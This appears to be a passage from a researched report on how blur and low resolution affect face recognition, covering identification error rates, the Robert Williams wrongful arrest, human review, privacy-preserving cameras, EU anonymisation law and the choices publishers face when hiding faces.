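Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*, measured how scores change as probes shrink. They used police photographs of 26,400 people from MORPH, the collection Merino and colleagues also used. Each person's most recent photograph was the probe, and the older ones went into the gallery. The researchers shrank the probes from 224 × 224 pixels to sizes between 84 × 84 and 28 × 28, and recorded each probe's best score against the right person and its best against anyone else.

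As the probes shrank, the right person's score fell while the closest stranger's barely changed. Suppose a clear probe scores 0.75 against the right person and 0.40 against the closest stranger. If shrinking the probe lowers the right person's score to 0.38 and leaves the stranger's at 0.40, the stranger ranks first. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because any threshold low enough to accept the right person also accepts the stranger.

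At 28 × 28 pixels, with about 9 pixels between the eyes, ArcFace ranked the wrong person first in more than 10% of searches for women. Gaussian blur with σ = 5 caused fewer of these errors, but the rate for women was still above 1%. Two other recognition models showed the same shift in scores.

These conditions were easier than those of a police search. Everyone in a probe image also had a photograph in the gallery, the software aligned the clear faces before shrinking them, and the gallery was hundreds of times smaller than Michigan's.

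### Is the person in the gallery at all?

A ranked search always puts somebody first, even if the gallery has no photograph of the person in the probe. Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, tested whether software can detect that the person is not in the gallery when the probe is very small. They used photographs of Black men from MORPH and shrank the probes to 18 × 18 and 14 × 14 pixels, which left about 6 and 5 pixels between the eyes.

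They compared three rules for deciding whether to accept the top candidate:

- **Fixed threshold:** the system uses one threshold, set on clear photographs, for every search.
- **Ideal threshold:** the researchers reset the threshold for each gallery and image size, using the correct answers. No police force could do this.
- **Consensus:** ten copies of AdaFace, trained from different random starting points, must all rank the same person first.

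The table gives the results for a gallery of 12,500 men with two photographs each.

| Pixels between the eyes | Rule | Searches accepted when the man was in the gallery | Searches rejected when he was not |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Fixed threshold | 33.0% | 100% |
| About 6 | Ideal threshold | 89.5% | 89.4% |
| About 6 | Consensus | 84.3% | 96.5% |
| About 5 | Fixed threshold | 0.9% | 100% |
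| About 5 | Ideal threshold | 64.1% | 65.4% |
| About 5 | Consensus | 33.2% | 98.4% |

On clear photographs, both thresholds gave the right result 99.8% of the time. At the smallest size, between 0.6% and 1.7% of searches for enrolled men passed the fixed threshold across all nine galleries. A system with a threshold set on clear portraits would therefore almost never return a false match for an image that small, because it would return almost no matches at all.

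An accepted search can still return the wrong name. At the smallest size, when the man was in the gallery and the top candidate passed the ideal threshold, that candidate was the right man in 66% to 84% of cases, depending on the gallery. Under the consensus rule, it was the right man in at least 97%.

The value of these rules depends on how often police search for people who aren't in the gallery. Suppose they run 1,000 searches with faces that measure 5 pixels between the eyes, and only 100 of the people are enrolled. At the rates in the table, the ideal threshold would return about 375 names, of which 42 to 54 would be right. The consensus rule would return about 48, of which 32 or 33 would be right. A stricter threshold would also return fewer wrong names, but it would miss more of the 100 enrolled people.

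Real galleries would probably make the task harder. At the smallest image size, overall accuracy at the ideal threshold fell from 71.9% with 2,500 enrolled men to 64.8% with 12,500. A gallery of 49 million images is almost 2,000 times the size of the larger test's 25,000, and may well contain a look-alike whom all ten models rank first. Pangelinan and colleagues leave open whether consensus would remain reliable at that scale. They also tested shrunken copies of clear portraits, not real surveillance images.

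Other photographs of the top candidate can also help predict whether the person in the probe is in the gallery. Bhatta and Dhakal (2025), in *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?*, trained a classifier to make this prediction from those photographs' positions in the ranking. If the top candidate is the right person, their other photographs should usually rank high. The method also worked on probes degraded by blur or low resolution.

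### Who gets the false matches?

*Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024) reports a NIST finding that false identification rates can differ between demographic groups by a factor of 10 or even 100, a much wider gap than for missed identifications. With blurred and shrunken probes, Bhatta and colleagues found a much larger difference between men and women than between African American and Caucasian people. Pangelinan and colleagues cite work by their own research group in which false identifications exceeded 20% when the probe or gallery images were poor, with substantial differences between demographic groups.

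Even if a model is equally accurate for everyone, the make-up of the gallery affects who is falsely matched. *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification* (2021) found that false matches between people of different demographic groups were about a tenth as common as those within a group. If the rates are 1 in 100,000 between groups and 1 in 10,000 within them, and a gallery holds 90,000 people from group A and 10,000 from group B, a search for someone from group A would return an average of 9 + 0.1 = 9.1 false matches. A search for someone from group B would return 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. If a gallery of arrest photographs over-represents one group, innocent members of that group will appear more often in the results.

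### The arrest of Robert Williams

In 2018, a thief took several watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. Detroit police sent a blurry still from the shop's video to the Michigan State Police for a face recognition search, according to *Williams v. City of Detroit*, a summary by the ACLU, which represented Williams.

Merino and colleagues reconstruct the search from court documents. The video had yielded three stills with "low pixel density". An assessment rated their quality as poor, but the search went ahead. The gallery of about 49 million images included arrest photographs and current and expired driving licences. Two recognition programs, one from about 2018 and the other from 2011, each returned 243 candidates. An expired licence photograph of Williams was ninth on the newer program's list. An image analyst picked it out, reporting several features consistent with the still.

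There were reasons to doubt this result. Williams's current licence photograph was also in the gallery, but neither program listed it, and the older program did not list the expired one either. Bhatta and Dhakal's method, which uses the ranks of a candidate's other photographs as evidence, would have counted the missing current photograph against Williams. A consensus rule would not have returned his name at all, because he wasn't first on either list. Both methods came years later, and the older program, from 2011, was a weak check on the newer one. But even without these methods, a high rank was poor evidence, because some image had to come ninth whether or not the gallery included the thief.

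Williams was later picked out of a photo lineup. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested him outside his home in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for thirty hours. His was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest to follow a false face recognition match. He sued in April 2021, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. Biometric Update's *Michigan to adopt strongest laws in the US on police use* reports that his settlement with the city bars its police from arresting anyone solely because of a face recognition result or a lineup based on one.

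### How large should the face be?

The guideline of 64 to 128 pixels between the eyes comes from a US government body, the Organization of Scientific Area Committees for Forensic Science (OSAC). Biometric Update's *US OSAC argues live facial recognition can protect people without violating privacy* describes the document as a framework for live face recognition, released in early 2024. It therefore covers cameras that scan passers-by, not a detective's search with a single old still. The range is a recommendation, and systems don't necessarily stop working below it.

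Even the lower figure, 64 pixels, is more than six times the 10 pixels at which ArcFace still classified 95% of Merino and colleagues' portrait pairs correctly. However, that test compared only two images at a time.

Merino and colleagues cite guidelines from the Major Cities Chiefs Association, an organisation of police chiefs, under which a human expert should judge whether a still image is suitable before police search with it. That safeguard failed in the Williams case, where the search went ahead with images rated poor. Bhatta and colleagues suggest a more objective check based on a face's blur and resolution, which software can readily estimate. A police force could test its own system on deliberately degraded images and refuse to search with any image below the quality at which errors start to rise.

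### Do human reviewers catch the errors?

Police procedures rely on a person to reject the machine's false matches. This safeguard is weak for small faces, because untrained viewers did little better than guess when the eyes were 10 pixels apart, yet remained fairly confident.

*What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* describes a test by Heyer and colleagues in which Australian government face examiners worked through lists of 10, 50 or 100 candidates. With longer lists, they made more false identifications and found the right person less often. The analyst in the Williams case had two lists of 243 candidates. Clothier and colleagues found that more accurate algorithms also make the examiner's task harder, because the wrong candidates they return look more like the person in the probe image.

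Edakoth and colleagues found a similar effect when they made the threshold stricter. They showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of different people that four commercial algorithms had wrongly matched. Each volunteer judged nine of these pairs and three pairs of the same person. The volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches made when the algorithms' false match rate was between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, but 21% of those made when it was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. They also rejected about a third of the pairs that showed the same person. A search of 49 million images needs an even stricter threshold, so the remaining false matches should be even harder to spot.

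The photographs in that test were all high quality, and the volunteers did not know what the algorithm had decided. A police reviewer may have a blurry still and know that the software has already chosen the candidates. Reviewers could do better with training, and they may notice scars or tattoos that an algorithm ignores. The volunteers' error rates also varied almost twofold between algorithms of similar accuracy, so the choice of software matters.

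In *Unlocking the power of partnership*, averaging a person's ratings with a machine's generally improved on the better of the two only when their accuracies were close. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect performance scores 1, the person could trail the machine by about 0.09 before the combination became worse than the machine alone. On small portraits, where ArcFace led untrained viewers by up to 45 percentage points, averaging in the viewers' answers would probably be less accurate than using ArcFace alone.

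A witness may also struggle to reject a look-alike. In the photo-lineup experiment, 104 students studied photographs of a man until they could recognise him, then viewed six portraits one at a time. In most of the lineups, the man was missing and the "suspect" was the closest look-alike that ArcFace found in a gallery of 500, 5,000 or 24,000 images.

| Images in the gallery | Average similarity of the look-alike to the man | Students who picked the look-alike | Students who correctly picked nobody |
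|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.18 | 8.2% | 58.7% |
| 5,000 | 0.25 | 8.7% | 56.3% |
| 24,000 | 0.41 | 20.2% | 37.5% |

With the largest gallery, students picked the look-alike more than twice as often as they picked each of the other five portraits on average. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because there were only eight target faces, and the lineups for the largest gallery used a partly different set from the earlier ones. There is weaker evidence that larger galleries also make witnesses more confident in a wrong choice. Average confidence was 6.2 out of 10 for the largest gallery, 5.4 for the middle one and 5.8 for the smallest, and only the difference between the largest and the middle one was statistically significant.

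A lineup is not an independent check on a face recognition search, because the software selected the suspect for resembling the culprit. Under an Indiana law that took effect in 2026, police may not hold a lineup for a suspect identified by face recognition unless other evidence also points to that person. The Indiana Intelligence Fusion Center's *Face Recognition Privacy Policy* (2022) already required each result to carry a statement that it was an investigative lead and not a positive identification.

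### Exposing the right person or accusing the wrong one

A coarse image can expose the person in it, especially to someone who already has a short list of candidates. An employer who wants to know which of 500 staff attended a protest needs a model only to choose among them. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, a search of all 500 would produce 0.05 false matches on average. A date, a place or a uniform can narrow a search of the whole country to a list of that size. The experiments with 40 and 530 people are a reasonable guide to this risk if the searcher has suitable photographs of everyone on the list.

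The same image can also lead to an accusation against someone who was never near the camera. This is more likely with a large gallery, and even more likely if the person in the picture isn't in it. Better recognition models should reduce wrong accusations, but they would also make it easier to expose the person actually pictured. Blurring faces in published pictures doesn't protect someone like Williams, whose own clear licence photograph put him at risk.

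## What do blurring and low-resolution cameras protect?

Blurring protects people best from strangers who only look at a picture. It protects them much less from friends, or from software with labelled photographs of them. Publishers still use it for everything from politeness towards passers-by to hiding a witness from a government.

### What publishers rely on

YouTube added its blurring tools after advocacy by WITNESS, according to anlen and Ivens, who now think such tools may protect people less than they seem to. The tools do work against casual viewers, but McPherson and colleagues' network identified the correct person, out of 40, in more than half of its YouTube-blurred frames. YouTube also receives the clear video before blurring it, so the person's safety depends on how well the company and the uploader guard the original.

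Google Street View automatically blurs faces and number plates in its photographs of public roads, but any face the software fails to detect stays clear. The photographs also show where people were standing, so a neighbour will probably recognise a man watering the plants outside his house, however strong the blur. The blur is probably enough to protect the many passers-by whom nobody is looking for.

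Blurring a research dataset has a different weakness because sharp copies may already be in circulation. In 2021, the maintainers of ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs used to train image classifiers, blurred the faces in it, but sharp copies had circulated for years. Anyone who has one can match a blurred photograph to its original by the background, without face recognition.

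### Is a 16 × 12 video anonymous?

A camera that records only coarse images never creates a clear original that needs protecting. Ryoo and colleagues proposed such cameras for robots and wearable devices that need to recognise what people are doing but not who they are. Wei and colleagues describe the choice between hiding identity in the camera and hiding it afterwards as mainly a choice about whom to trust. If software blurs the video after recording, anyone who gets access before then can see the raw footage. *SoK*, a 2026 survey of video anonymisation by Amar, Moured and colleagues, gives the example of Verkada, a security-camera company. In 2021, hackers gained access to live and archived video from more than 150,000 of its cameras, including some in hospitals and prisons.

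Ryoo and colleagues shrank public videos to 16 × 12 pixels, rather than building a low-resolution camera, and trained software to recognise the activities in them. The table compares their results with the best 320 × 240 results they cite for the same video collections.

| Videos | Accuracy at 16 × 12 | Best cited accuracy at 320 × 240 |
|---|---|---|
| People interacting with a robot, filmed by the robot | 96.4% | 96.7% |
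| Activities filmed from a dog's back | 67.4% | 73.0% |
| 51 kinds of action, mostly in film clips | 28.7% | 57.2% |

To argue that their videos are private, Ryoo and colleagues compared them with another experiment. In 2016, the best recogniser of tiny faces got about 50–60% right when the faces were 16 × 16 pixels and there were 180 possible people. The group expected it to do worse with more people. Faces in their own videos were at most 5 × 7 pixels and often 2 × 2 or smaller, so they concluded that reliable recognition would be difficult for both machines and people.

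The comparison is weak support for that conclusion. A blind guess among 180 people is right 0.6% of the time, so a recogniser that scores 50% at 16 × 16 is already a serious threat to privacy. The argument therefore depends entirely on accuracy falling much further at 5 × 7, and Ryoo and colleagues did not run a recogniser on faces of that size. Models have also improved. On TinyFace, where the average face is about 20 × 16 pixels, the best rank-1 score rose from 44.8% in 2018 to 76.2% in 2026.

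In the same year as Ryoo and colleagues' paper, McPherson and colleagues trained a network on portraits of 40 people. It then identified almost everyone in other posed portraits of them that had been pixelated to about 6 × 7 squares. This suggests that 5 × 7 pixels can be enough to identify a face when there are few candidates. A face in a 16 × 12 video would be harder to identify because it moves, turns and blends with the background at its edges. But a robot in a family home would have only four or five people to tell apart, and it could do that from their height alone.

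The argument is much stronger for a search of a whole city. The eyes on a face 5 pixels wide are about 2 pixels apart. When Pangelinan and colleagues tested police portraits with about 5 pixels between the eyes, a system with its threshold set on clear photographs accepted only 0.9% of searches for men who were in the gallery.

Ryoo and colleagues also consider one frame at a time in their argument, but slightly shifted frames together hold more detail than any one of them, as Cavedon and colleagues showed by attacking pixelated video. A person walking past a fixed camera produces these shifts.

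Shrinking a 320 × 240 video to 16 × 12 makes each new pixel cover 20 × 20 old ones, so full recovery would need 400 frames, each shifted by a different amount. At 30 frames per second, that is at least 13 seconds of video in which the face neither turns nor changes expression, which is unrealistic. Partial recovery needs far fewer frames. Sixteen with suitable shifts could in principle turn a 5 × 7 face into a 20 × 28 one, about the size at which the best models do fairly well on TinyFace, though noise and movement would reduce the detail recovered. Ryoo and colleagues tried to enlarge their videos fourfold and recovered no facial detail, but they used a 2016 network designed for still images, so their result doesn't show what combining frames could achieve.

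Even if nobody can recognise the face, the video shows what people do, as intended. Amar and colleagues distinguish identity disclosure, where a viewer learns who someone is, from attribute disclosure, where a viewer learns something sensitive about them, such as their health. Anyone who knows that an elderly man lives alone in a flat can learn from a 16 × 12 pixel video how often he falls. Ryoo and colleagues also cite a survey in which similar processing made people less sensitive about their privacy. The survey measured how people feel about the camera, and they may feel safer than they are.

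They also suggest that a camera could switch to high resolution in an emergency. A hacker who controlled the switch could record sharp faces, so including it would remove the main advantage of low-resolution hardware.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Campro*, tried to protect faces inside the camera without lowering the resolution. A camera's built-in processor mixes the red, green and blue readings and adjusts the brightness to make a natural-looking picture. The researchers chose processor settings that made faces hard to recognise but left people easy to detect. Ten recognition models identified only 0.3% of the faces. The protection also withstood attackers who knew the settings and retrained their models on the altered images.

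Simply inverting the colours also worked at first. An older recogniser, FaceNet, matched the inverted face to the original in only 1.6% of 1,000 pictures, but anyone who knows about the inversion can reverse it. The optimised settings are harder to undo, but because the image keeps most of its detail, a later model may find a way. They also leave body shape and movement visible.

### Who might be looking?

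Strangers match very small faces poorly, even with a clear photograph for comparison, but they can now put a published picture through a refocusing tool. anlen and Ivens report that people have used open-source tools of this kind to identify Tinder users who had "liked" their profiles. If most of the refocused face is invented, it may also lead a stranger to the wrong person.

Acquaintances can recognise a face in images too small for strangers to do so, and they can also recognise the person's coat, dog or street. So ordinary blur has never reliably hidden people from those who know them. This matters most for witnesses and victims, who may have more to fear from a neighbour or an employer than from the public. Details published later, such as the person's job in a follow-up article, may also help acquaintances recognise them.

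Ordinary recognition systems, trained on clear faces, fail on strongly degraded pictures but work on milder ones. ArcFace, for instance, worked with 10 pixels between the eyes but not with 5. Developers increasingly train recognisers on poor images, so next year's software may recognise faces that today's commercial software cannot.

A recogniser adapted to blur is much more dangerous when its gallery includes the person in the image. Amar and colleagues assume that an attacker knows the anonymisation method and its settings, has reference photographs, and can either retrain a recogniser on obscured images or build a program to reverse the anonymisation. This is sensible for a published picture, since most blurring tools are available to everyone. McPherson and colleagues' network and Zhai and colleagues' Revelio both identified most of the celebrities in their tests after training on other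 photographs of them.

Someone on a short list of candidates can therefore expect no protection from light blur or pixelation, and little from the heavy blur in these tests. In a search of millions, false matches make the person harder to find but put others at risk of being misidentified. The gallery can also grow after the blurred image is published. A woman with no photographs online may appear in a tagged wedding picture two years later, which can then be compared with the old blurred image.

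Other cues can identify a person whose face is completely hidden. Amar and colleagues list gait, body shape, clothing and background, and warn that an attacker can combine clues from successive frames and several cameras. Oh and colleagues' system identified 71.3% of people with blacked-out heads when it had labelled pictures of them from the same event. Suppose six people film a protest and one of them blurs a woman in a green coat. If her face is visible in any of the other five videos, or in one posted later, the coat links it to the blurred figure, however strong the blur.

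### When is a blurred face still personal data?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies only to personal data, which Article 4(1), as reproduced by the law firm Osborne Clarke, defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A photograph relates to the person it shows, so a blurred photograph is personal data if that person is still identifiable. Under Recital 26, an explanatory passage available from activeMind.legal, this depends on the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify someone, taking into account cost, time, the technology available and technological developments.

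The EU Court of Justice clarified in September 2025 that the same data can be personal for one holder and not for another. The Court's *EDPS v SRB* (2025) concerned the Single Resolution Board, an EU body that deals with failing banks, which had passed pseudonymised data, with codes in place of names, to another organisation. Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) explains that the Court held such data is not always personal. But the Board could identify the people itself when it collected the data, so it still had to tell them who would receive it. Digital Watch's *SRB GDPR case withdrawn from EU court* reports that the case went back to a lower court, where both sides withdrew it. The Court of Justice's interpretation still guides regulators.

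The most detailed official advice since the ruling is *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities. Under the draft, identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a given context so that it becomes possible to treat them differently, and this doesn't require a name. The draft describes a street where several people wear black suits and several are walking dogs, but only one person is doing both. That combination identifies the person even if their face is blurred.

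Anonymity requires the chance of identification to be insignificant in practice, but not zero. The EDPB's list of those who might try to identify someone includes friends, neighbours, investigative journalists, police, foreign intelligence agencies and criminals, though not all of them matter in every case. The EDPB also counts help from others, so a company that can't identify someone itself but could easily hire a firm that can still has a likely means of identification. It cautions against assuming that nobody would be motivated to try, because motives are hard to judge and can change.

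On this test, a blurred photograph can be anonymous for a tourist but personal data for a neighbour who recognises the subject's dog. A newspaper has to consider both viewers, because anyone can see what it publishes. In an earlier case about a press release, the Court of Justice took account of what investigative journalists could find out, since they were among the intended readers.

It is less clear how accurate an attack must be. The EDPB says the result must be reliable enough to single somebody out and treat them differently. In its example, an analyst correctly infers one employee's salary but cannot tell which inference is right, so the method doesn't count as effective. A face search that returns thousands of false matches would probably not count either, for the same reason. A system that picks the right one of 530 people more than half the time might well count, particularly if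 its score also shows which answers to trust.

Under the guidelines, blurring a face is itself processing of personal data and needs a legal basis. A publisher that can still identify the people in its blurred pictures, for example because it kept the originals, must continue to treat those pictures as personal data. Publishers should not describe pictures as "anonymous" or "de-identified" if people in them remain identifiable. A picture becomes personal data again if better technology makes identification likely, so the EDPB recommends checking old material periodically. The board's 2020 guidelines on video devices accept blurring as a way of erasing personal data only if nobody can recover the data afterwards, which is now hard to ensure with light blur.

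The July 2026 guidelines are not final. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) gives 30 October 2026 as the end of the public consultation. The definition of personal data itself was also in dispute during the year. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding to Article 4(1) that information is not personal for an organisation that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use. In February 2026, the EDPB and EDPS (2026) urged legislators to reject this, arguing that it went beyond the Court's rulings and would significantly narrow the concept. (The EDPS supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions.)

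The member states agreed with the regulators. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* in October 2026 that the Council, which represents the governments, would keep the existing definition. Parliament still had to settle its position before negotiations between the institutions could begin. The existing definition and the Court's reading of it apply until the institutions agree on a change.

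### Choosing a protection

It is safest to film a threatened person without ever showing the face. anlen and Ivens describe how Human Rights Watch changed its filming in 2024. Its teams used to rely on darkness, blurring or later editing. They now film people looking away from the camera, behind an object or as a shadow, and they keep landmarks and other identifying details out of the picture. This also protects the person if someone steals the raw footage. However, viewers can't see the speaker's expression, and the method works only when the crew controls the filming, so it can't help with a video that a bystander has already made of an attack.

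For existing pictures, the most common recommendation from the experts anlen and Ivens consulted was to put a solid block of colour over anything that could identify the person, including tattoos, number plates and buildings. A block over the face leaves no facial detail for software to work with, as long as it replaces the pixels in the published file instead of sitting on a removable layer above them. A restoration program can still draw a face there, but that face will be made up. Clues outside the block remain, so covering the eyes or even the whole face may achieve little if the clothes are distinctive.

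Solid blocks also change how people respond to a picture. anlen and Ivens argue that a blurred face keeps a human presence in the scene and shows roughly what is happening, while a black square can distract readers or make the victim seem less human. This matters to organisations that document abuse, because pictures help them counter denial and win support. Covering buildings and street signs may also remove the details that let others verify where an event took place. An organisation can limit this loss by keeping the original securely and showing it to a court or an independent investigator, though someone could steal it.

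Another option is to replace the face with a generated one and then blur the result, so that anyone who reverses the blur gets the substitute. anlen and Ivens tried this on footage of a child crying in an ambulance, using Photoshop to generate the new face. When they ran the unblurring tool on the blurred result, it produced an older man who appeared to be screaming in pain. The approach has some experimental support, since two programs that replace faces kept correct identification to 15% or less in Todt and colleagues' tests.

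Replacing a face with a generated one has its own dangers. Editors may have to upload the face they are protecting to a company's AI tool, and the company might use it for training. The new face may resemble the original too closely, or resemble a stranger, who could then be accused. A human rights organisation that admits to generating part of a picture also gives its opponents a reason to question the rest. A small newsroom may lack the software or the time to replace faces.

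A blur strong enough to be safe would lose most of what makes blurring attractive, because it would remove the expression and leave little except patches of skin and hair colour. To reduce a pattern of 4 cycles across the face to 0.1% of its contrast, the standard deviation σ of a Gaussian blur must be about 15% of the face's width. For a face 256 pixels wide, that is 38 pixels, three times Zhai and colleagues' heavy setting.

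The experts therefore suggested combining several kinds of damage, such as shrinking the face, adding noise, compressing the picture heavily and treating the hair and shoulders as well as the face. They considered this more effective than one heavy blur. It makes an attack harder, but perhaps not by much. Revelio failed on JPEG-compressed pictures until Zhai and colleagues trained it on such pictures. Shrinking the face and covering a larger area are more dependable because they remove information instead of only disturbing it.

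For video, the experts also suggested a blur that changes over time, but this could weaken the protection. An attacker can choose the frame with the weakest blur, and if a mosaic shifts relative to the face, each frame reveals averages of slightly different areas. Random noise that changes with each frame also cancels out when software averages many frames. An editor who wants to keep some impression of a face should probably cover it throughout with one still image of very low resolution, which gives the attacker only one frame to work with.

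Blur remains reasonable when only casual viewers matter. Usually nobody would spend an afternoon searching for a person in a market crowd, a child in the background of a school photograph, or someone in a street scene. Blur spares them recognition by strangers, lets the reader follow the scene, and takes almost no effort. But the publisher has to guess that nobody is looking for them, and a woman in the crowd may be hiding from a violent partner. For this reason, a publisher can cover a face completely on request and remove any picture that isn't needed. anlen and Ivens recommend publishing images only for a clear and defensible reason.

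The method a publisher first uses to hide a face matters because the publisher cannot alter copies that other people have saved, even if it later replaces the blurred photograph on its own website with one that has a solid cover.
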